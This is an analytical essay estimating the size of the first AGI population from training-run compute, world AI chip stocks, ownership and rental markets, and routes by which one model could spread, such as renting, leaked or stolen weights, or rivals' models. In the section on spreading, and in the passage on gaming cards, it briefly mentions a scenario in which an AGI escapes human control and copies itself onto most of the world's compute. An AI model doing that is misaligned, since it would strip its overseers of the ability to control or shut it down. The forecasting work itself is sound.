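In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected that, given the clusters planned for about 2027, the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Models at the time could write a page in about 20 seconds, or about 33 tokens per second if a page has 500 words. That is about 30 times as fast as a person types, but only four times as fast as a person thinks, by Epoch AI's estimate. Amodei assumed that faster chips would keep offsetting the slowdown from larger models.

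Parts of these forecasts can now be tested. Davidson expected GPT-5 to have 5 trillion parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that the actual model uses at most 300 billion per token. OpenAI did sell a model that was probably much larger, GPT-4.5, for $150 per million output tokens, ten times GPT-4o's launch price, but GPT-5 cost $10. Aschenbrenner's assumption of a flat price per token has therefore held up better than Davidson's tenfold increase. But it doesn't account for growth in the number of tokens used, which is part of why Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models were getting more expensive to run.

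Amodei's figure of "millions" of instances already looks about right for models of GPT-5's size. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's total compute at about 1.7 million H100e. At the efficiency and compute per token that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's models, those chips could generate about 770 million tokens per second, enough to run 23 million copies at 33 tokens per second each. However, GPT-5 is not an AGI, and running that many copies would take all of OpenAI's chips.

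Finishing Karnofsky's 10^30 FLOP training run in 100 days would take 116 million H100e running at peak speed, several times as many as the world has.

### Five methods and their results

Stewart Hunter and Taylor tried to be more systematic. They started from Epoch AI's projections of the largest training run feasible each year, which rise from 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 1.9 × 10^29 in 2030, when electricity supply becomes the limit. If the 2030 run takes 100 days, the developer must have 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

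They then estimated how much compute each AGI would need, using four methods and a fifth that adjusts the others. The table shows their results for 2030 and the compute per token that each result implies, counting 10 words (13.3 tokens) per second as the work of one person.

| Method | Main assumption | FLOP per token | AGIs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Training takes 900 billion times as much compute as writing one token, as with GPT-3 | 2.2 × 10^17 | 7,800 |
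| Flat cost | A token takes as much compute as in 2024 | 2.7 × 10^11 | 6.1 billion |
| Human brain | Each AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s | 7.5 × 10^13 | 22 million |
| Chip capabilities | A model 100 times the size of GPT-4 runs on 102 million H100e | 3.9 × 10^14 | 20 million |

The fixed-ratio method gives so few AGIs because it implicitly assumes that training data doesn't grow. The ratio of training compute to compute per token is always three times the number of training tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion. Keeping the ratio at 900 billion therefore means training the AGI of 2030 on no more text than GPT-3, a fiftieth of what Meta used for Llama 3. All the extra compute would go into a model with 110 quadrillion parameters, which nobody would build. With GPT-4's ratio, the method gives between 52,000 and 6 million copies, depending on how many parameters GPT-4 uses per token and which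 speed counts as one person. The paper calls the fixed-ratio method its least appealing. It also prints GPT-4's ratio 100 times too low, but its population figures are correct.

The flat-cost method starts from an estimate that in 2024 ChatGPT had about 26 million daily users, who each made 15 requests a day and got 2,000 tokens in reply to each. That is 9 million tokens per second, which the method scales up in line with the projected growth of training runs. For 2025 this implies 9 trillion tokens per day, about half of the 19 trillion that Epoch AI later estimated for OpenAI, so the method was fairly accurate over one year. For 2030 it gives more AGI instances than there are people of working age in the world. That result requires training runs to grow almost 800-fold in five years. It also requires an AGI's tokens to take no more compute than a 2024 chatbot's, and each to be worth as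 much as a token of human thought.

The human-brain method depends entirely on Carlsmith's estimate. With the 10^14 FLOP/s that Byrnes prefers, 22 million becomes 220 million.

Only the chip method accounts for the limits that memory bandwidth puts on inference. It starts from an estimate that an H100 running GPT-4 generates 256 tokens per second. It then assumes that the model of 2030 will take 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-4 and so have about 100 times as many parameters, which reduces the speed to 2.56 tokens per second per H100e. The number of chips comes from an Epoch AI projection of 20 million to 400 million H100e in 2030. That range alone moves the result from about 4 million to 77 million AGIs.

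According to the same paper, better memory might bring chips from 15% of their theoretical speed to 50%, which would raise its estimate from 20 million instances to 65 million. Hardware seems to be improving in this way, since Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew faster than arithmetic capacity in the year to November 2026.

All of these results treat an AGI's output as equal, token for token, to a person's. To relax this, Stewart Hunter and Taylor introduced a term they call capabilities per token. It equals 1 if the AI needs as many tokens as a person for the same work, and 0.001 if it needs 1,000 times as many. They print this formula:

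AGI population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token)

The new term is in the wrong place. Dividing by 0.001 would make the population 1,000 times larger when the AI gets worse. By their own definition, the term should multiply:

**AGI population = compute × capabilities per token ÷ inference per AGI**

The figures in the results table were calculated by multiplying, so only the printed formula is wrong. At 0.001, the brain and chip methods give between 20,000 and 50,000 AGIs in 2030. This adjustment makes little sense for the brain method, though, because that method doesn't count tokens.

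The authors had no data for choosing a value, so they tried values from 0.1 to 0.00001. METR's software tasks now provide a rough estimate of 0.03 to 0.3, because GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person. The lowest values in the authors' table look far too pessimistic for software work, but other professional work could be much harder for the models.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor concluded that the first AGI population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of human-equivalents, with most methods giving results toward the upper end. This range is a judgement, since it leaves out the billions from the flat-cost method. They also averaged every number from the first four methods, which gave 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. These averages mean little, because they mix different years and give more weight to methods with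 more rows in their tables.

Finally, they suggested multiplying the result by up to 24: by 3 because AGIs do not sleep, by 4 because several projects might succeed, and by 2 because a developer could move its training chips to inference. The factor of 3 is reasonable when counting human-equivalents. The factor of 4 adds other developers' compute, so it does not belong in an estimate for one developer.

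### What the training run leaves out

Developers have far more compute than their final training runs use. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of three companies' research compute spending went to the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of training published models with the spending the companies disclosed when they went public. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because more than a third of its training compute may have gone to one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

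The 9.6% is a share of a year's spending, and a training run lasts only part of a year, so a run could have used more than a tenth of OpenAI's research chips while it lasted. If a single 100-day run took 10% of the year's research compute, it used about 36% of the research chips during those 100 days. Research and training took about 56% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so on these figures the training chips would be about a fifth of all its chips. A developer that used all its compute to run its AGI could then run about five times as many copies as the training-run method gives, or 1.5 million in Davidson's example. If the 10% covered several runs, the factor would be larger.

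Stewart Hunter and Taylor assumed that developers split their compute evenly between training and inference, so they allowed for a factor of only two here. But Epoch AI found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to inference or final training runs.

Two other corrections lower the number. The estimate assumes that training runs always last 100 days, but Epoch AI found that runs for leading models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach nine months around 2027, about the longest that makes economic sense. A nine-month run needs only 37% as many chips as a 100-day run that uses the same amount of computation, so those chips could run 37% as many copies.

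Chips also do less useful work in inference than in training. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed during the main part of training, but only 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the results. They assume less for reinforcement learning because much of it is inference, and their appendix gives an even lower range of 1% to 10%. If chips running an AGI also reach about 5% to 20% of their peak speed, the training chips could run roughly half as many copies as the simple calculation gives.

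### Why the authors set other compute aside

Stewart Hunter and Taylor recognised that a developer might also use compute it did not own. Inference can run on older chips than training requires, and data centre operators would have good reason to lease capacity if running AGIs paid well. An American company might be able to buy compute in the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan and the European Union.

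They gave two reasons for leaving this out. A company with an AGI would compete fiercely with other firms for chips, so it would have trouble getting compute it had not built itself. A government with an AGI would probably impose strict security, which would rule out most machines outside the project.

They also had in mind what they call an "AI coldsnap", in which AI stops improving at about human level for some time. This might happen if governments halted development, developers kept promises to pause, or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of new chips. The size of the first AGI population would then matter for years. But even if a chip shortage stopped the world's compute from growing, one developer could still rent more of it.

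The security argument holds as long as the owner can keep the model on its own machines. The competition argument is weaker, because developers already rent much of their compute from cloud companies.

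## How much AI compute exists and how much of it developers use

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of those chips were not yet running. If a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running then. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were.

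CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, which supports the higher figure. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server assembler receives the chips, well before they reach a data centre. The calculations below use 16 million H100e, or 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, unless otherwise stated.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the number of chips sold was also about 20 million. The match with the H100e figure is a coincidence, because one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips counts as about 2.5 H100e, while many older and cheaper chips count as much less than one. Nvidia made about half of the chips, and its chips provided about two thirds of the computing capacity.

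### How the count works

Few companies publish how many AI chips they sell. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the institute mostly works backward from revenue.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, and its comments to investors indicate which chips that revenue came from. Dividing a chip's revenue by its estimated price gives the number sold. For example, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from this hardware between February 2024 and January 2025, and roughly 80% of that came from the H100 and its close relative, the H200. At about $28,000 each, that is 2.9 million chips. The institute's full model, which calculates each quarter separately, gives 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

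Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell has much more computing power than an H100, Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, so the model may be about 8% too low for these chips.

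The other large makers' chips are harder to count. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which has them manufactured. The institute estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025, and it calculates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. It first estimated from the size of Amazon's data centres that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then disclosed that it had about 1.4 million. The error would have added only about 4% to the world total, because a Trainium2 has about two thirds of the computing power of an H100.

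Most of the estimates for a single type of chip could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The world total should be more accurate because it depends mostly on Nvidia, whose sales are the best documented.

### What the count leaves out

The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers, so they exclude older chips. They also include chips that owners have since retired. Neither problem matters much, because sales have grown so quickly. Only about 1.6 million of the 20 million H100e date from before 2024, so the total would fall by 8% even if owners had scrapped all of those.

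The count also leaves out chips from a few small designers, Nvidia's gaming cards and self-driving car chips, and all the ordinary processors in computers and phones.

Of the hardware left out of this total, gaming cards are the most likely to matter if a model leaked or escaped. The RTX 4090 has about a sixth of the H100's peak speed in the matrix arithmetic that language models mostly use, so it would take about 120 million of these cards to match the 20 million H100e. (Byrnes used a lower speed for this card, which leaves out its specialised matrix units.) Home computers might add to the total, but most have much slower graphics cards than the RTX 4090, and a large model would not fit in their memory. They would matter much more if an AGI could run on one gaming PC, as Byrnes expects, than if it resembled today's large language models.

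### How fast the stock is growing

The stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, as buyers added about 13 million H100e. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

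An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the total stock of AI compute had grown faster, about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. The stock grew especially fast at first because it started so small. If quarterly additions keep growing 2.5-fold per year, the stock's growth will eventually slow to that rate.

Most of the growth comes from spending. The largest buyers have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% per year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year. Together, these imply growth of about 2.2 times per year, slightly less than the measured rate. Total capital spending on AI was on course to approach $1 trillion in 2026, so it can't keep growing at this pace for long unless the economy also grows much faster.

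If buyers add 2.5 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2025, they will add about 33 million H100e, and the stock will reach a little over 50 million by the end of the year. If new chips take one or two quarters to start running, 30 to 40 million of those H100e would be running by then. This is an extrapolation, but sales of at least one kind of chip have been growing faster than it assumes. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100e, which was twice as much as in the quarter before.

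The compute forecast that accompanies AI 2027 has held up well so far. Dean published it in April 2025, so its figures for 2023 and 2024 are retrospective estimates.

| End of year | Dean | Based on Epoch AI's sales data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million H100e | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million (extrapolated) |
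| 2027 | 100 million | |

The forecast for 2025 was only 10% too low, but this was partly luck. Dean expected about 2.1-fold growth in 2025, when the real figure was about threefold, and a higher starting estimate helped offset that error. The two sources nearly agree on Nvidia's sales in 2023, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million H100e. However, Dean assumed that other makers supplied another 0.8 million that year, compared with only about 0.2 million in the sales data, and that the world already had 2 million from before 2023, compared with about 0.3 million. Some of the gap comes from chips that the data leave out.

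If growth continues at 2.5-fold, the stock will pass Dean's 100 million before the end of 2027.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their share came to about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Google has the most, about a quarter of the world total, because of its TPUs.

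OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI has mainly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that rents them out, so a developer can be one of the world's largest users of compute and barely appear in the ownership data.

The five owners use their chips in three main ways: renting them to customers, supplying their own AI labs, and running AI inside their products, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta has no cloud business, so it does only the last two. It is unclear which use takes the most compute.

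Chips can also change users quickly without changing owners. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI developer formerly called xAI. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, roughly half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used in December 2025, counting research, training and inference. The last column compares each estimate with the 16 million H100e that were probably running.

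| Developer | H100e used | 90% confidence interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. If only 12 million H100e were running, their share was 51%.

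The estimate for OpenAI is among the more reliable because the company disclosed that its data centres could supply 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into compute, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles Nvidia's sales. The mix matters because newer chips do more computation per watt. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1,450 watts, while a Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s.

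A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices. It gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the first result.

Anthropic's figure depends on a less neutral source, an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. But one campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana already had about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total of more than a million H100e is plausible.

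The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's search and advertising systems, though some of the cloud half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind, rather than OpenAI, may have been the largest user.

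The estimate also depends on which chips are counted. It leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which OpenAI does not control. Including them might raise the estimate by up to 25%. The estimate does include the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them.

The figures for 2026 are less complete. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026 imply that its compute will about quadruple again, to roughly 7 million H100e. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold per year, compared with OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more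 than in all of 2025. Part of the increase came from higher prices, because the price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### What the rest of the compute does

That leaves about 10 million H100e that were running at the end of 2025 but not being used by any of the five labs. There is no full breakdown of their use, but Google and Meta account for many of them. Google had about 4 million H100e in operation, of which DeepMind used about 1.6 million. Google used most of the remaining 2.4 million to serve cloud customers (including Anthropic) or to choose search results, videos and advertisements. Meta bought about 2.3 million H100e, and in mid-2025 outside analysts thought about half of its compute went to recommending posts and advertisements.

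These recommendation systems are now large AI models. Many are transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, and they need a lot of compute because they serve billions of people.

Other developers of language models use some of the rest. They include the Chinese labs, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover, and the many companies that run open-weight models. Cloud companies may use up to 5% of the world total to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Models for images, video, speech, biology and robotics also use some.

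Most of the world's AI compute was not used to build or run the most advanced language models. A developer with an AGI could not simply take these chips, but they are already installed, mostly in the data centres of a few companies that already rent chips to others.

### From one developer to the whole world

If OpenAI used 1.74 million of the 16 million H100e that were running, using all 16 million would multiply the number of instances of its model by about 9. If only 12 million were running, the multiplier is 7. If 16 million is right, the 90% interval for OpenAI's use gives a multiplier between 7 and 13. An estimate of 10 is good enough for most purposes.

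The multiplier is larger for smaller developers, about 13 for Anthropic and 26 for SpaceXAI. If a small developer built the first AGI, it would therefore gain proportionally the most from access to other companies' chips.

The training-run method starts from a much smaller number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the run lasted 100 days and the chips reached 30% of their peak speed.

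- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips did 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
- At 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, that takes about 193,000 H100s.
- 16 million ÷ 193,000 = 83.

The number of chips is realistic, since xAI had a cluster of about 200,000 in early 2025. If the chips run at 40% of peak speed, as Dean assumes, the multiplier would be 110, and at 20% it would be 55. The length of the run matters even more, since a nine-month run of the same size would need only about 71,000 chips, and the multiplier would exceed 220.

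Another estimate uses OpenAI's spending, which suggests that about a fifth of its chips work on the main training run at one time. That would be about 350,000 H100e.

| Starting point | H100e | Multiplier if 12 million are running | If 16 million are running |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's compute | 1.74 million | 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI's training run, at a fifth of its compute | 350,000 | 34 | 46 |
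| Grok 4's training run | 193,000 | 62 | 83 |

An estimate that counts only the training chips, like Stewart Hunter and Taylor's, would therefore be roughly 50 to 100 times as large if the AGI could run on all of the world's AI compute. This assumes that the other chips would run the model as efficiently as the developer's own and spend the same share of their time on inference.

The multiplier from OpenAI to the world seems to have fallen in 2026, while the multiplier from the largest training run to the world seems to have risen. If OpenAI has 7 million H100e at the end of the year and the world has 40 million running, the multiplier from OpenAI is about 6, down from 9. GPT-6 Astra now has the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. On the same assumptions as for Grok 4, that run needed about 360,000 H100e, which makes the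 multiplier from the training run about 110, up from 83. It rose because the largest known run less than doubled in size while the world's compute grew about 2.5-fold. However, many of the newest leading models have no published estimate, and if one of them took much more compute to train than GPT-6 Astra, the multiplier from the training run would be smaller.

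## How one trained model could spread to most of the world's compute

At the end of 2026, the largest developer probably uses about a sixth of the AI compute in operation. Its model could spread to most of the rest if the developer rented other companies' chips or if other people obtained the model's weights (its parameters). Rivals could instead fill those chips with equivalent models of their own. Byrnes also mentions a scenario in which an AGI escapes human control and gets copies of itself running on most of the world's compute.

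### Renting other companies' chips

Byrnes argues that companies with AGI would outbid other customers for chips. Suppose Company A has AGIs that can replace skilled people in any remote job, and Company C is a cloud provider. Company A can turn C's chips directly into revenue, so it can pay more for them than any other customer. It spends the revenue on renting more chips, which bring in more revenue, until it has rented all the chips on the market. If Company B also has AGI, A and B both outbid everyone else, and C's chips run AGIs whichever of the two wins.

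A rough calculation supports the claim that an AGI developer could outbid everyone else for computing power. In late November 2026, an Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) chip rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e, so the rent is about $91 a day per H100e. If an AGI needs as much compute as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, one H100e does about 0.7 human working days of work per day. If it needs 8 million tokens per working day, one H100e does about five. At $120 an hour, the price Ord used for a software engineer, one H100e's daily work is worth between $700 and $4,800. Even at the lower figure, Company A could sell the work at a quarter of the human price and take in almost two dollars for every dollar of rent.

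This assumes that customers buy everything the AGIs can do. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that they would at first. Compute only produces revenue once customers decide to spend money with Company A, and some will be slow to decide whatever the price. Cloud providers have also promised capacity to other customers. The commenter expected ordinary customers to still be bidding for compute between the AGI's launch and the end of the developer's first round of renting. AGIs would therefore gain only a small fraction of the world's compute in that period, though even that could multiply their number. Stewart Hunter and Taylor agreed that contracts would make some of the chips unavailable. They expected the developer's access to grow but could not tell how fast.

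Byrnes accepted that Company A might not have enough money or signed contracts at first. At the late November price, renting 40 million H100e, roughly what the world has running, would cost about $1.3 trillion a year. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's stock market debut that month raised $81 billion, the most on record. That would rent the world's AI chips for about three weeks, or 6% of them for a year. Company A would therefore have to pay for most of its growth out of revenue, as Byrnes supposes, and its own bidding would push prices up.

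Existing contracts might delay one model's spread less than they seem to, because the stock of chips grows quickly. If running compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of the compute running at the end of the year is new. A developer that rented all the new chips would have most of the world's compute within a year, without taking over any existing contracts. However, Epoch AI points out that customers have already committed to much of the upcoming capacity too.

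### What the market for chips has done so far

No developer has an AGI yet, but the leading developers' revenue from their models already shows how quickly a company with a good model can get more chips.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had used 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In its simple example, two companies with a combined share of 20% quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so their share grows by a third each year. That share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. At the same rates, the five American developers that together used about 38% in December 2025 would reach 80% in a little over two and a half years.

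The gap in growth rates now looks wider than in that example. World compute seems to be growing about 2.5-fold in 2026, and OpenAI's about fourfold. If Anthropic's is growing at least as fast as OpenAI's, their combined share of world compute is rising by about 60% a year, which would take it from 20% to 80% in about three years. But fourfold growth is hard to sustain, because once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can't grow faster than the total. By Epoch AI's estimate, quadrupling every year would then require capital spending on AI to more than double annually.

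Anthropic's recent compute deals are the best evidence on how the rental route works. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company signed these agreements after demand for its Claude Code and Cowork agents surprised it. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to a draft prospectus cited in Parekh (2026), *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit*. Epoch AI's figures imply that it spent about $9 billion on compute in that period, so its revenue exceeded its compute costs. It still lost $80.7 billion, most of which must have had causes other than compute.

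The rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, a division of SpaceX, has since grown into a much larger deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the two companies' filings. In June, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips in Colossus 1 and its successor. By October, it had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived, which it expected in December, and up to $120.5 billion in total by 2029. At the B200 price above, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.1 million H100e, nearly 3% of the world's running compute. The first chips changed users quickly, with Anthropic announcing the deal on 6 May and ramping up its use of them during May and June.

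This resembles Byrnes's auction in that a company with its own AI lab rented chips to a rival that could earn more from them. By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Elon Musk warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI. But SpaceX had other reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres and that the site's chips did not match. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, suspects that SpaceX also wanted the revenue to improve its accounts before going public.

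Other suppliers compete with Anthropic too. Parekh's breakdown of its planned spending includes $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's and $31 billion for Microsoft's, and all three companies develop their own models. This weakens Stewart Hunter and Taylor's argument that competition would keep a developer from getting chips it had not built itself, because competitors have so far been willing to rent out chips for enough money.

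The same purchases also support doubts that renting would be fast. Before the SpaceX deal, Anthropic was so short of chips that it tightened subscribers' limits at busy times of day, according to Alderson. Chips have also become more expensive to rent. After the rise of about 30% early in the year, the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia chips by another 17% to 21% in October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

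Much of the computing capacity Anthropic has arranged will take years to arrive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of its planned purchases depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or can be terminated. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this by the end of September 2027. To cover the shortfall, it buys more expensive short-term capacity, including $5 billion in one quarter.

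The commitments are also risky. Anthropic has to pay for its compute even if demand slows, while its customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A developer with an AGI would face the same risk until its revenue was secure. At the 2026 pace of renting, one company would need years to put its model on most of the world's compute. An AGI would attract customers and investors faster, but its developer would still have to wait for data centres to be built and for other companies' contracts to end.

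### Published or stolen weights

Byrnes expects that if an AGI's weights reached the internet, people all over the world would start running it immediately. The 10-trillion-parameter model in Dean's example takes up 5 TB, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over an hour. Running a model this size takes dozens of connected H100-class chips, which ordinary cloud data centres can provide.

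Long contracts would hardly slow this route, because customers who reserve chips can still choose which model to run on them. Thousands of companies that already own or rent chips could switch to the AGI without anyone raising $1.3 trillion. They would switch wherever running the AGI was worth more to them than their existing use of the chips. Meta, for example, might keep using many of its chips to select posts and advertisements, because that is already very profitable.

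Developers routinely publish the weights of less capable models. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers release many of their best models this way, so the gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates how far open models trail. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Open models could be further behind, since Chinese developers don't have to publish everything they build. The gap may also be growing. A commenter on the post thought Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made it much harder for them to use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

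It is less clear how much people use open models. Epoch AI thought in May 2026 that demand for them might be surging, but gave no figure. At the end of 2025, open models and many other uses together ran on about 10 million H100e, so open models probably used well under half of the world's AI compute. Still, many companies already know how to run a downloaded model.

If an open AGI appeared 6 to 12 months after the first AGI, the world could run more instances of it, because there would be more chips and each instance would need less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year and the compute available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year, the world could run roughly 3 to 8 times as many instances as on the day the first AGI appeared.

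Developers can refuse to publish their model's weights, and governments can forbid them from publishing. Neither can do much after publication, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep copying them.

A model could spread without its developer's consent if someone stole its weights. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that its security was not yet good enough for its next generation of models and delayed training, mainly to protect the weights better. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. A criminal might publish or sell stolen weights, but a government would have good reason to keep them for itself. The AGI would then spread through that country's chips but might not reach most of the world's compute.

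### Rivals with AGIs of their own

The world's chips could also end up running AGIs without any one model spreading. In the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them builds an AGI, others will probably follow soon, and each will run its own model on the chips it already uses.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor expect other successful projects to raise the AGI population only modestly, and the figures for December 2025 support this. The five leading American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Byrnes expects a much larger effect because he includes the auction, in which several companies with AGIs would bid for everyone else's chips. Their bidding would raise chip prices and give chip owners much of the profit from AGI, but it would not reduce the number of AGIs.

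These AGIs would be instances of different models. One company's model might use five times as much compute per instance as another's, so the formula has to be applied to each model's share separately and the results added. The models would also have different owners and faults, so if one developer discovered a dangerous flaw in its model and shut down every copy it controlled, the other companies' AGIs would keep running.

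### What could keep a model on its developer's machines

Security is a reason not to rent chips, because the developer has to put its model's weights in another company's building. Anthropic already does this with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. A developer might decide that this is too risky for an AGI and run it only on machines it controls. Byrnes agrees with Stewart Hunter and Taylor that a government might restrict its own AGI in this way. He thinks a company might too, and he would welcome either.

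Governments could also restrict models that private companies have built. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a possible law for the most advanced AI that would require risk assessment, outside testing and evaluators placed inside companies. He also wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance, and measures to slow frontier AI development more generally. Ortutay reports that these could include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels until safety and security have improved to match.

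If a government blocks the deployment of an existing AGI, few instances will run while the block lasts. If it blocks training instead, the AGI will appear later, when the world has more chips to run it.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would probably require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. The size of that lead also limits how long national rules could keep AGIs off most of the world's chips. American rules might hold back American models but would not stop a Chinese developer from building its own AGI and letting others run it.

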